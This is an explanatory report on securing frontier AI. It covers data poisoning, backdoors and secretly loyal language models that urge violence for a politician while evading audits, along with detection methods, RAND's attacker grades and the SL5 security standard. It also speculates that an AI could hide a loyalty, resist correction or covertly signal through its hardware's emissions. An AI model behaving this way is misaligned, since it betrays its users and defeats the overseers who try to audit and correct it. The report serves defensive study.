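At least some inductive backdoors can be detected, although Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for detecting either attack. Draganov and colleagues tested two datasets from Betley and colleagues, and a filtering model given a description of the attack identified every poisoned example in both. A real defender wouldn't have that description, but filters might still catch these backdoors if defenders can guess what an attacker wants. By contrast, defenders couldn't reliably stop the Phantom Transfer attack even with perfect knowledge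 of it.

### Building a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) used post-training to build the first models with a narrow secret loyalty, in this case to a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. In other situations, they behaved like normal assistants.

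The researchers trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to one politician, using about 60,000 conversations. Many of these showed the model refusing in situations similar to those meant to activate the loyalty, or when a different politician stood to gain, which taught it when not to act on the loyalty. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to activate it, and in at most 1 per cent of those about another politician.

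Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models as an outside auditor would, without looking at the weights. Auditors found the secret loyalty 0 per cent of the time, whether they knew only that one might exist or knew which situation activated it. When they knew the politician's name, the best technique found it 17 per cent of the time on one model and less often on the others.

In the experiment, a loyalty was also much harder to install than a simple backdoor. A backdoor that gives a fixed reply to a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 training examples in the same setting, while the loyalty took the full 60,000. An outsider would struggle to place that many carefully matched conversations in a company's private data. The loyalty was also less consistent when an automated auditor steered the conversation, so an attacker couldn't rely on it in every situation.

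In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee (2026) argues that a broader loyalty would also require the model to understand what its principal wants, hide the loyalty from its developer and have enough ability and access to do serious damage. He thinks models already understand well enough, or nearly so, but he is less sure they can hide a loyalty. He expects them to be capable of catastrophic harm once they can automate AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors.

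The loyalty would also have to survive the developer's later training. Banerjee expects that an attacker who installed it early would have to train the model to resist correction as well. Installing it at the end would not avoid this problem, because companies keep updating their models after release. He therefore thinks a sensible attacker would wait until automated researchers are good enough to do the difficult training work. This is a reasoned forecast, and nobody has shown that a loyalty can pass from one generation of frontier models to the next.

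### Swapping or editing the weights

Swapping the finished weights file gives an attacker the most control, because they can test the altered model first. It is also difficult, because they would need write access to a file that the company has good reason to guard. They would also need a copy of the real model to start from, or the replacement would be noticeably different.

Editing a few of the existing weights might take less work. Random damage is easy to spot, so a careful attacker would make subtler changes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) showed that changing a small part of a model's weights can create a backdoor. The paper focuses on models that anyone can download, where a user may get an altered copy from someone other than the original developer.

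### What each defence would catch

Access controls limit who can change data, filters and weights. They can stop an intruder from swapping the weights, and they make tampering harder for an employee if a second person has to approve each change. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing knowledge of the filters between teams, although this slows the work and leaves a few people with unusual power over it. Access controls don't stop the developer's own software from collecting poisoned data from the public web. They also don't reliably stop executives, who may be able to override them.

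Records of data origin show where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and how it changed afterwards. For text that a model wrote, they should also identify the model. If a company discovers a backdoor, good records can help it find the source and work out which other models are at risk. They also make it harder for an insider to add data secretly. But a record can list a web page's address accurately without showing that the page is poisoned.

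Signed checkpoints are saved copies of the weights with a cryptographic signature, which no longer matches if anyone alters the file. They are the best defence against someone swapping or editing the weights, as long as the company protects the signing keys and regularly compares the model it is running with the signed copy. They can't detect tampering through the training data, because the company will sign a poisoned model as genuine. They also work less well during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed copy to compare them with. An auditor could recompute part of the run, as with sabotage of the calculations, but this check is imperfect because saving the full state at every step would take an enormous amount of storage.

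Data screening can catch crude poison and sometimes subtler poison. Lamerton and Roger had a small commercial model rate 100 random conversations from their training data for anything concerning. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations rated most concerning were poison. When only about 3 per cent was poisoned, one of the top three was, which would have been enough to start an investigation. But these samples are tiny, and the poison openly encouraged violence, which makes it easier to spot. Screening mostly failed against the Phantom Transfer attack.

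Developers can test a filter by planting known bad examples and checking whether it removes them. This test would reveal an insider who had disabled or weakened the filter, but not poison that the filter was never able to recognise. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to isolate outside data until they have screened it, but acknowledge that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem. Stricter filters would also remove more good data, which makes the model worse.

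Behavioural tests, which examine what a finished model does, are good at detecting reduced ability and constant bias. When Draganov and colleagues questioned the pro-Reagan models, a judging model flagged something odd every time, compared with 30 per cent of the time for a clean model. The same questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Banerjee thinks loyalties should be easier to test for than other hidden goals because there are few plausible principals. He counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as senior officials and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if he includes staff with access to training. But the tester also has to guess what activates the loyalty, so even a short list of principals can require many trials. Testing 25 principals in 1,000 possible situations, with 20 trials of each combination, would take 500,000 trials.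 Lamerton and Roger consider an exhaustive search impractical even for a moderately broad range of possibilities.

A buyer could also compare models from different developers, since an attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them. Banerjee recommends this but expects one company to pull far ahead, leaving no equally capable model for comparison. Models that seem independent might also share a hidden preference if developers train on each other's outputs (distillation), as American officials accuse several Chinese companies of doing. Phantom Transfer worked even when one company's model wrote the data and another company's model learned from it.

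A tester who inspects a model's weights may not need to guess the trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) separated poisoned from clean adapters with 100 per cent accuracy in three families of models, at sizes of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. Adapters are small add-on files that change a model's behaviour. They contain only the changes, so a suspicious pattern is much easier to find in an adapter than in a whole model.

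The results for complete models are less encouraging. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A company could use the "backdoored" label but would learn almost nothing from the "suspicious" one. Tanveer also used these models to develop the scanner, so it may do worse on new ones.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three sophisticated methods of searching for the trigger never found it, but did find other inputs that made the models misbehave.

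A simpler method was to try about 24,000 candidate triggers one at a time and see which caused the bad behaviour most often. It found the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates, which a real defender couldn't be sure of doing. A defender could test every word in a vocabulary of that size, but there are 576 million possible word pairs, and too many longer phrases to test. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor, although a model that is unusually easy to push into bad behaviour is worth investigating further.

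These checks can all miss something, so companies also need run-time monitoring, which tracks what a model does in use and blocks suspicious actions.

Together, these defences protect the weights file fairly well but the training data poorly. A company with signed checkpoints and strict access controls could detect most swaps, so a well-informed attacker would probably poison the data instead. Subtle post-training poison with a trigger, added by an insider, seems hardest to catch because it can pass both the filters and the behavioural tests. Access controls and good records are probably the best available protection, since they limit and record who adds data and don't require anyone to recognise the poison.

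### Is it too early to prepare?

Banerjee and Aarne accept that states currently have little reason to sabotage models, but reply that "early preparation is prudent". The objection that states have little reason to do this is reasonable for the attacks they discuss, which make a model less capable. Poisoning a rival's data to make its model slightly worse takes a lot of effort, may not work, and may show up on benchmarks.

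The objection is weaker for backdoors. Intelligence services already want access to other countries' computers, and coding agents already run commands on them. A backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues built would be valuable today if it worked on a commercial agent. But a state has more dependable ways to break into a computer than publishing text and waiting months for a model to learn from it, so it might still not bother.

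By Banerjee's own argument, attackers who want to give a model secret loyalties will probably wait until AI can automate AI research. That could be soon. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. An attacker who plans to act at that point has reason to recruit insiders and study companies' filters now.

The most urgent defences to prepare are those a company can't add later. Text published today may enter training sets for years, and a developer that hasn't recorded where its data came from can't reliably reconstruct this later. Signing a model file after an attacker has swapped it only certifies the wrong file. Records and signatures also help against ordinary mistakes, so they are worth having even if no state ever attacks. The case for buying detectors of broad secret loyalties is much weaker, because nobody has yet built a model with such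 loyalties to test them on.

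## How can defenders anticipate what an adversary will do?

Defenders usually try to anticipate attacks by *threat modelling*, a structured way of working out who might attack and how they would go about it. It has five steps:

1. List what is worth taking or breaking.
2. List who would want to do so.
3. Estimate what each of them can do, given their money, skill and existing access.
4. Trace the routes that lead from each attacker to each target.
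5. Work out which route gives that attacker the most for the least cost and risk.

Armed forces and software companies were anticipating adversaries' actions long before frontier AI models existed. The approach now common in AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security and 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies.

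RAND began by choosing one target, the weights. They are valuable to a thief and easier to guard than most secrets. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, and few people need to read the whole file, whereas an engineer can memorize a model's design. So RAND's choice partly reflects what a company can protect, which isn't always what a thief most wants.

### RAND's five grades of attacker

RAND sorts attacks into five grades of *operational capacity*, from OC1 to OC5. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

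| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
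| OC5 | 1,000, some years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

RAND's OC grades describe operations, so one intelligence service can run operations at several grades. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but only a handful of operations anywhere reach OC5. A company therefore has to consider how much a government wants its model as well as how capable that government is.

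Insiders don't fit well on RAND's scale of attacker capability. A disgruntled researcher may have no budget or hacking skill, but already has access that a team of ten professionals would spend months trying to get. RAND puts insiders and such teams in the same category, OC3, because it thinks stopping them requires a similar investment, though it acknowledges that the necessary defences only partly overlap.

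### The 38 routes, and who can use them

RAND then listed 38 routes to the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. It included a route if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to non-public cases. Outsiders can't check that testimony, but without it the list would have left out some methods that only states use.

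The experts scored each route from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each grade of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are rough averages, and RAND discarded any opinion that known cases contradicted. These are some of the results, as RAND published them:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
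|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a known flaw the company hasn't fixed, though a fix exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using an unknown flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover of the site | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

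A score of 5 for tricking staff means that the trick will probably bring the thief closer to the weights, not that the thief will probably get them. Most thefts take several such steps. If a theft needed three steps and each worked 80 per cent of the time, the whole operation would work only about half the time. The scores also assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security, so a well-defended developer should do better.

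The table helps a company decide which defences it can leave until later. At least nine routes (RAND counts eight in its text), including getting a spy hired, score 1 for every grade up to OC3 and higher for states. A company that worries only about criminals can mostly ignore these routes. RAND used the same reasoning to build its five security levels, one for each grade of attacker.

The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about states, and about break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human spies. The scores are therefore least reliable for states, the attackers that governments worry about most.

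### How others have used and revised the method

AI companies now refer to RAND's scale in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes one company that promises security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2", the level meant to stop most OC2 attacks. The paper objects that RAND says such a system can "likely" stop these attacks but gives no probability. The objection is fair, because one company might take "likely" to mean 60 per cent and another 95 per cent, and both could claim to meet the same standard.

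Other researchers have applied the grades to different problems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses OC1 to OC3 to describe criminals who might use AI against ordinary businesses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws on all five to describe who might abuse a model that anyone can download.

RAND itself published the main revision in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five grades but changed the target from weights to research methods. Methods are harder to guard because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The new list has 44 routes, six of them specific to stealing methods, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into revealing conversation and learning secrets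 from former staff. The 20 participating experts consistently named human intelligence as the greatest concern. They also rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, mostly because of defenders' mistakes, such as leaving passwords exposed.

The grades of attacker may stay useful for longer than the scores for what each grade can do. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), published in May, found that AI gave people below expert level no statistically significant help with hacking, and that participants generally struggled even with it. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agents available in April had made hacking ability much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. An OC1 attacker still has $1,000 and a few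 days, but can now do more with them than RAND's experts assumed in 2024.

### Attackers switch routes

A list of routes shows what an attacker could do. To predict what they will do, a defender has to compare the routes as the attacker would. A simple measure of a route's worth is

chance of success × value of what the attacker gets − cost.

Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a model is worth 100 to an attacker who has three ways to get it. Distillation usually works but produces only a partial copy, worth 20.

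| Route | Chance of success | Value if it works | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit an insider | 30% | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Break in | 20% | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Distil the model | 80% | 20 | 2 | 14 |

The attacker recruits an insider. The company responds with strict controls that cut the insider's chance of success to 5 per cent, so that route is now worth nothing (5 − 5 = 0). The attacker then distils the model instead, for a net gain of 14.

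The controls cut the company's expected loss from 30 to 16, but it could have achieved the same result with less money. The attacker prefers distillation once the insider's chance of success drops below 19 per cent, so cutting that chance further, to 5 per cent, gained the company nothing against this attacker. Spending some of that money on making distillation harder would have been better.

This conclusion depends on what the attacker wants and how many people they have. An attacker who needs the complete model has no use for a partial copy and would break in instead. An attacker with enough people might try all three routes at once, which would make the extra controls on insiders worth having after all.

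An attack may also cost a state less than a defender expects. RAND warns against pricing an attack as if it had to be developed from scratch, because a state can reuse tools and software flaws it already has. If the break-in in this example cost 2 instead of 10, it would be worth 18, more than distillation, and a defender who used market prices would predict the wrong route.

Defenders can make an insider leak less likely by letting fewer people read the weights, because small individual risks add up quickly. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, imagined a company that was 98 per cent confident in each of its 50 employees. If all 50 can read the weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent. Limiting access to ten employees cuts the chance of a leak from 64 to 18 per cent. The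 2 per cent risk per employee is a guess, and the calculation assumes that people decide independently.

### Testing the forecast with red teams

A threat model is a forecast, and a company can test parts of it by hiring a *red team* to attack its systems. RAND recommends outside teams that realistically imitate the attackers the company is worried about. An OC2 test might use one skilled person for a few weeks. An OC3 test would need about ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million, which a frontier developer can afford.

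A company can't hire an OC5 team of 1,000 people to test its defences, but it can give a smaller team a head start, such as an employee's account and the system's designs. The team then skips a stage that a state would probably get through anyway and tests what an attacker could do next. RAND already includes this kind of extra access in the tests it recommends for companies that want to stop OC3 attackers.

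Red teams have to obey the law, so they can send staff a fake email but can't blackmail an engineer or threaten her parents. As a result, the attacks through people that most worried RAND's experts in 2026 get the weakest tests. Companies also exclude some routes from testing. OpenAI's bounty rules excluded attacks on the help forum through which Hacktron reached OpenAI's code, so a tester who followed the rules would have missed that route.

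A failed attack is also weaker evidence of security than it seems. If an attacker of a given grade has a 30 per cent chance of getting in, three red teams of that grade would all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A successful attack is much more informative, because it proves that there is a way in.

### Exercises and war games

Besides using red teams to test its systems, a company can test its staff's decisions with tabletop exercises, in which they talk through an invented attack as the organiser feeds them new information. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) suggests scenarios such as the theft of a model or an attack on the training process. Such an exercise can reveal that nobody knows who is allowed to cut off customers or return to an earlier version of the model.

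In a war game, a second team plays the attacker and responds to each of the defenders' moves, which makes it a better test of how an attacker might switch routes. If the defenders secure the weights, the other team can target a supplier or start distilling the model, and the defenders learn what an attacker's second choice might be.

Governments need this practice too. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) advises them to settle how they will make decisions before AI can plan and carry out cyberattacks, since nobody knows exactly when that will be or what the AI will be able to do. But a war game can't show how likely an attack is. The players know there will be one, and they choose from options the designer thought of.

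### What governments know, and what companies hear

Governments can learn about an attack before it reaches its target, because they intercept communications and recruit sources inside foreign intelligence services. A company sees only what happens on its own systems. Gekker and colleagues write that companies often don't hear about an attack on another company until the same thing happens to them. The experts they consulted ranked sharing threat information second in importance among their priorities for AI security, behind a national strategy to deter attacks.

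Developers and government agencies already share some information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinates some of the leading developers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA runs a group that works with companies. In September 2026, American agencies published the warning signs of distillation for any developer to use. Gekker and colleagues consider these efforts too patchy and want a dedicated body for AI.

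Companies complain that the government gives them too little information in return. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage*, reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, while some executives call that help one-sided. Agencies may hold back because a warning can expose a source or spoil an investigation, or because the person who most needs it has no security clearance. They can sometimes avoid these problems by telling companies what to look for without explaining how they know.

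The December 2026 hearing on the Nvidia case suggests that officials and company leaders can each fail to share information with the other. *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told senators he never reported the relationship and officials never warned him that the woman might have ties to Chinese intelligence. In AlterNet's *Congress ignoring biggest question in the Trump pal scandal* (2026), a counterintelligence expert asks why the FBI and CIA did not step in. They may have missed the relationship, or they may have known and chosen to keep watching. Nobody has proved that she was a spy, so they may also have had too little evidence to warn him.

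### How threat estimates go wrong

Defenders often wrongly assume that an adversary thinks as they do. In September 1962 American intelligence analysts judged it unlikely that the Soviet Union would base nuclear missiles in Cuba, partly because the risk seemed too great. About a month later, a spy plane photographed the launch sites. An AI company that highly values its model weights may similarly assume that every thief wants them, but Linwei Ding took documents about Google's chips and data centres. War games can hide this mistake, because American engineers playing Chinese officers may still make the choices they would make as themselves.

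The mistake is even easier to make when the attacker is an AI, because RAND grades attackers by people, months and dollars, none of which describes a model already running inside the company. Gekker and colleagues want separate threat models for AI systems that attack the computers they run on.

Defenders also tend to prepare for the last attack. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that unidentified drones appeared over Langley Air Force Base and nearby sites on about 17 nights in December 2023, and that defences against drones still lag behind the threat. A base with good fences and guards was ready for older kinds of intruder. A developer that responded to the strikes on Amazon's data centres by spending its whole security budget on drone defences would make the same mistake, because its next attacker might be an employee.

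Other estimates exaggerate the threat. In the late 1950s many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a few. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had the broad, lasting effects that officials, theorists and journalists predicted. Attackers struggled to predict the results of their operations and to find enough experts, though he thinks AI may change this.

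Analysts are tempted to exaggerate because people blame them much more for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes. Exaggeration also does more damage when a government acts on the estimate before anything has happened. ITIF (2025), another American think tank, wants the government to focus on pre-empting Chinese economic espionage instead of investigating it, partly by blacklisting universities it considers complicit. Pre-emption relies on a forecast instead of the evidence of wrongdoing that an investigation requires, so it punishes people who have done nothing if the forecast is wrong.

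Defenders can also make the opposite mistake of judging only from the attacks that somebody caught, which is as misleading for hacking as for insider theft. In the SolarWinds operation, which began in 2019, hackers linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software. About 18,000 organisations installed the compromised updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of them for further attack. Sella Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the hackers had about 14 months before anyone noticed. A threat estimate made during those months from public cases alone would have missed one of the largest spying operations then under way.

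Suppose, for example, that criminals attack AI companies 100 times in a year and states attack them 20 times. If companies detect half of the criminal attacks but only one in 20 of the state attacks, they will see 50 criminal attacks and one state attack. States will seem to be responsible for 2 per cent of attacks when the true figure is 17 per cent.

RAND makes this argument to explain why its own scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. But the argument can justify almost any number of attacks, depending on the detection rate assumed. One detected attack implies 20 real ones if defenders catch 5 per cent, and only two if they catch half.

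### How to tell a sound estimate from an alarmist one

Outsiders usually can't see the secret evidence behind a threat estimate, but they can check the reasoning. A sound estimate specifies an attacker, a target and a route. RAND's scores do this, but some of the figures it quotes alongside them don't. For example, RAND notes that the FBI's director implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, but that figure doesn't show how many of them target AI companies or what they could take.

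Defenders should also be able to say what evidence would lower their estimate. Some people treat every captured spy as proof of a huge threat and a lack of captured spies as proof that the spies are skilled, so no evidence could change their minds. It is reassuring that RAND, in its work on novice hackers, published an unexciting result in May as well as a worrying one in June.

It also helps to ask who would profit from an estimate. Gekker and colleagues report that better standards for red teams came second in their ranking of cost-effective priorities. Three of them work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, and its researchers helped design the study. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The ranking may still be right, but a similar finding from people with no financial interest in red-teaming would be more convincing.

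The best check is a track record, which requires forecasts with numbers. A common measure is the *Brier score*, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that a company runs ten red-team tests and three succeed. A forecaster who gave each test a 30 per cent chance of success scores 0.21. An alarmist who said 90 per cent every time scores 0.57, and someone who complacently said 1 per cent scores about 0.29.

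Companies could fairly cheaply collect forecasts of whether a red team will get in, since they already run the tests. The results would show who understands the company's weaknesses. But a forecaster who predicts these tests well may still be wrong about whether a foreign government will decide to try to break in, and too few such decisions are known to score forecasters on them.

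## What would it take to keep out a capable state attacker?

To keep out a capable state, an AI company would have to cut its most important models off from the internet, run them on chips with protections that no manufacturer yet fully offers, and vet its staff almost as closely as an intelligence agency does. No frontier developer is known to do all of this. In 2024 RAND defined this level of protection as the highest of five, and a draft standard published in March 2026 specifies part of it in detail.

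### The five security levels

Each level should stop the grade of attacker with the same number, and each includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, regular software updates, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on guarded servers, encrypted transfers, hardware security keys for staff, outside reviews |
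| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people with access to the weights, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for some staff, background checks on investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, strict limits on suppliers, eight layers |

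A company at SL2 does ordinary security well, but it has no real defence against its own employees. From SL3 upwards, defenders must assume that the attacker already has an employee's access or knows of a software flaw that the defenders don't know about. At SL4 they also stop trusting software at the most critical points and use hardware to enforce the rules.

One of the SL4 measures is *confidential computing*. Computers normally encrypt data in storage and in transit but decrypt it for processing. Confidential computing keeps the data in a protected part of the machine during processing, so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. The experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, although the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later, Gekker and colleagues still ranked it fourth among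 the most important things to do.

Defenders need many layers of security because states have so many ways in. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through any one layer. Two independent layers would let the attacker through 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent and eight layers 0.4 per cent. Real layers are rarely fully independent, since one administrator's password or a flaw in one widely used program may let an attacker through several at once. Extra layers in one place also can't make up for a gap elsewhere. If a researcher keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop, a thief can steal it without facing the layers that protect the original.

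RAND wrote that systems at the four lower levels "can likely thwart" the attackers they are meant to stop, but that a system at SL5, the top level, "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of its attackers. It judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on SL4 and SL5 ranged from the view that SL3 measures would stop anybody to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

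### A network with no way in

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it. This first version covers only measures that take years to arrange.

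The assumed attacker is in RAND's OC5 category, with 1,000 experts, years to work, a budget of up to $1 billion, and access that its government has built up over decades.

Keeping the protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world would guard against remote hacking. Hacktron's route into OpenAI started at a public help forum, which such a network would not have. But someone can still carry an attack in. The Iranian plant that Stuxnet damaged had no internet connection either, and a mole installed the virus.

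A closed network also can't serve the public. A company would have to sell access to a different model or run the same one somewhere less secure, where a thief would then try to steal it. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models for users at SL5.

The network can cover several sites joined by encrypted links. A spy might tap the cable between two sites, so each link has two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers. That way, a flaw in one device, or a secret deal with its maker, wouldn't expose the traffic.

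This network contains smaller *weight enclaves*, which hold only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, such as those that train and run the model. All code must pass testing and carry a cryptographic signature before it can run there, which should stop an intruder or a rogue researcher from running a short script that copies the weights. Experiments that the AI designs would run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges.

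### How a slow connection protects weights

If an attacker gets past all of that unnoticed, the enclave has one more defence, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave. It relies on weights being enormous and most legitimate traffic being small.

A thief needs at least

time = size of the weights ÷ speed of the connection.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

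Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, because it depends on the model's size and on how long the attacker can wait. At 1 megabit per second, stealing the full file would take 93 days. That is a long time for a criminal, but the attacker in this draft has years. By itself, the limit would only give the company three months to notice the theft, and by then the stolen model might be a little out of date. The thief could cut the time to 46 days by compressing each weight to half a byte, with some loss of quality. A thief who used only a tenth of the connection to avoid attention would need two and a half years for the full file.

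The limit also has to be high enough for useful work. As a rough example, suppose 10,000 copies of a model each send out 100 tokens a second, at four bytes per token. They would need 32 megabits per second, and at that speed an attacker could steal the weights in about three days. The draft suggests processing more of the data inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave. If the reasoning made up 90 per cent of the text, the limit could drop to 3.2 megabits per second and the theft would take 29 days.

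This trade-off probably explains some of the heated argument among the experts RAND consulted. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and hardly affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and did that work serious harm.

Limiting bandwidth disrupts training across several sites the most. The sites have to keep combining what each has learned, and in the simplest method each site sends an update about as big as the model, with a number for every weight. One exchange at 1 megabit per second would take three months, while an ordinary large run may need an exchange every few seconds.

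Thiergart and colleagues therefore require each enclave to stay in one building, forbid direct network links between enclaves, and want companies to move large files on encrypted drives. They tentatively suggest a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day by courier. The terabyte would fit on one drive, but a 90-day run would allow only 90 exchanges, and they admit that such training may prove infeasible.

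They are also unsure whether the rule is necessary. It rests on their doubt that anyone can secure a long-distance link against a top state, even with several encryption devices in a row. They ask for evidence either way. If the rule stays, a company may have to put a whole training run on one site, which would protect the weights but give a saboteur a single target.

Slow connections don't protect short secrets. A page of plain text is about 24,000 bits and would cross a 1-megabit-per-second connection in a fortieth of a second. The estimated 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding copied from Google would take less than six minutes. Thiergart pointed out in her talk that a valuable research secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which an employee can remember. Protection for ideas has to come from the closed outer network, the building and the people.

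### Chips that don't trust their own servers

AI chips sit in servers that ordinary processors control. A hacker who takes over the server, called the *host*, may be able to read the chip's memory and copy the model's weights. The draft would instead have the chip control the host's access to its memory. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the chip would block the host from part of its memory before decrypting them there. It would then encrypt the results before letting the host back in.

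Other features protect against attackers with physical access to the equipment. Chips would encrypt the data they send each other, so tapping the cables between them would be useless. They would reject any firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) without the manufacturer's signature, and prove their identity before receiving data. Since the weights must be unencrypted somewhere for the chip to compute with them, the chip would also need protection against physical tampering, and might erase its secrets if it detected any.

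Current products fall short. Thiergart and colleagues note that some of the protections in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a secure area of the server's ordinary processor, and that commercial manufacturers don't try to defend against physical attacks. Even if every operation on the approved list is harmless on its own, a hijacked host might run them in an order that gradually leaks the weights. The chip could enforce an approved order, or the company could allow only a few large operations that experts have checked in advance. Both ideas still need work, as does a sealed hardware module for holding weights, which Gekker and colleagues rank eighth among their priorities.

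### Buildings that don't leak

Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals, and its power use changes with the work it is doing. A well-equipped spy nearby can sometimes reconstruct secrets from either. The draft borrows its defences from American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The protected areas would have radio shielding, filtered power lines, soundproof walls and no windows.

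Racks that process the weights would have their own shielding, strong enough to cut signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion in power. This is partly a precaution against the model itself, because Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced AI could vary its hardware's emissions to send covert messages.

Interlocking double doors should stop people from slipping in behind an employee. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, so a hidden recorder like the one OpenAI found behind its television would be out of place. These measures would do little against a drone strike like the ones on Amazon's data centres.

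The company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building, which is an important weakness. The draft leaves open whether this certification would provide much assurance compared with government accreditation.

### Vetting people, and watching them in pairs

To guard against recruited or planted insiders, the draft has the company first sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and every 13 months for the most sensitive.

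Employees' obligations increase with their access. At the third level, they have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth, they also report travel, and the company interviews them and their references. Custodians of the weights work under intensive monitoring and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

Such rules would have forced Ding either to report a Chinese company's job offer and his own start-up, or to break the rules long before Google caught him. But a dishonest employee won't report himself, so the rules only help if someone checks that employees follow them. Ding allegedly had a colleague scan his badge to hide that he was abroad.

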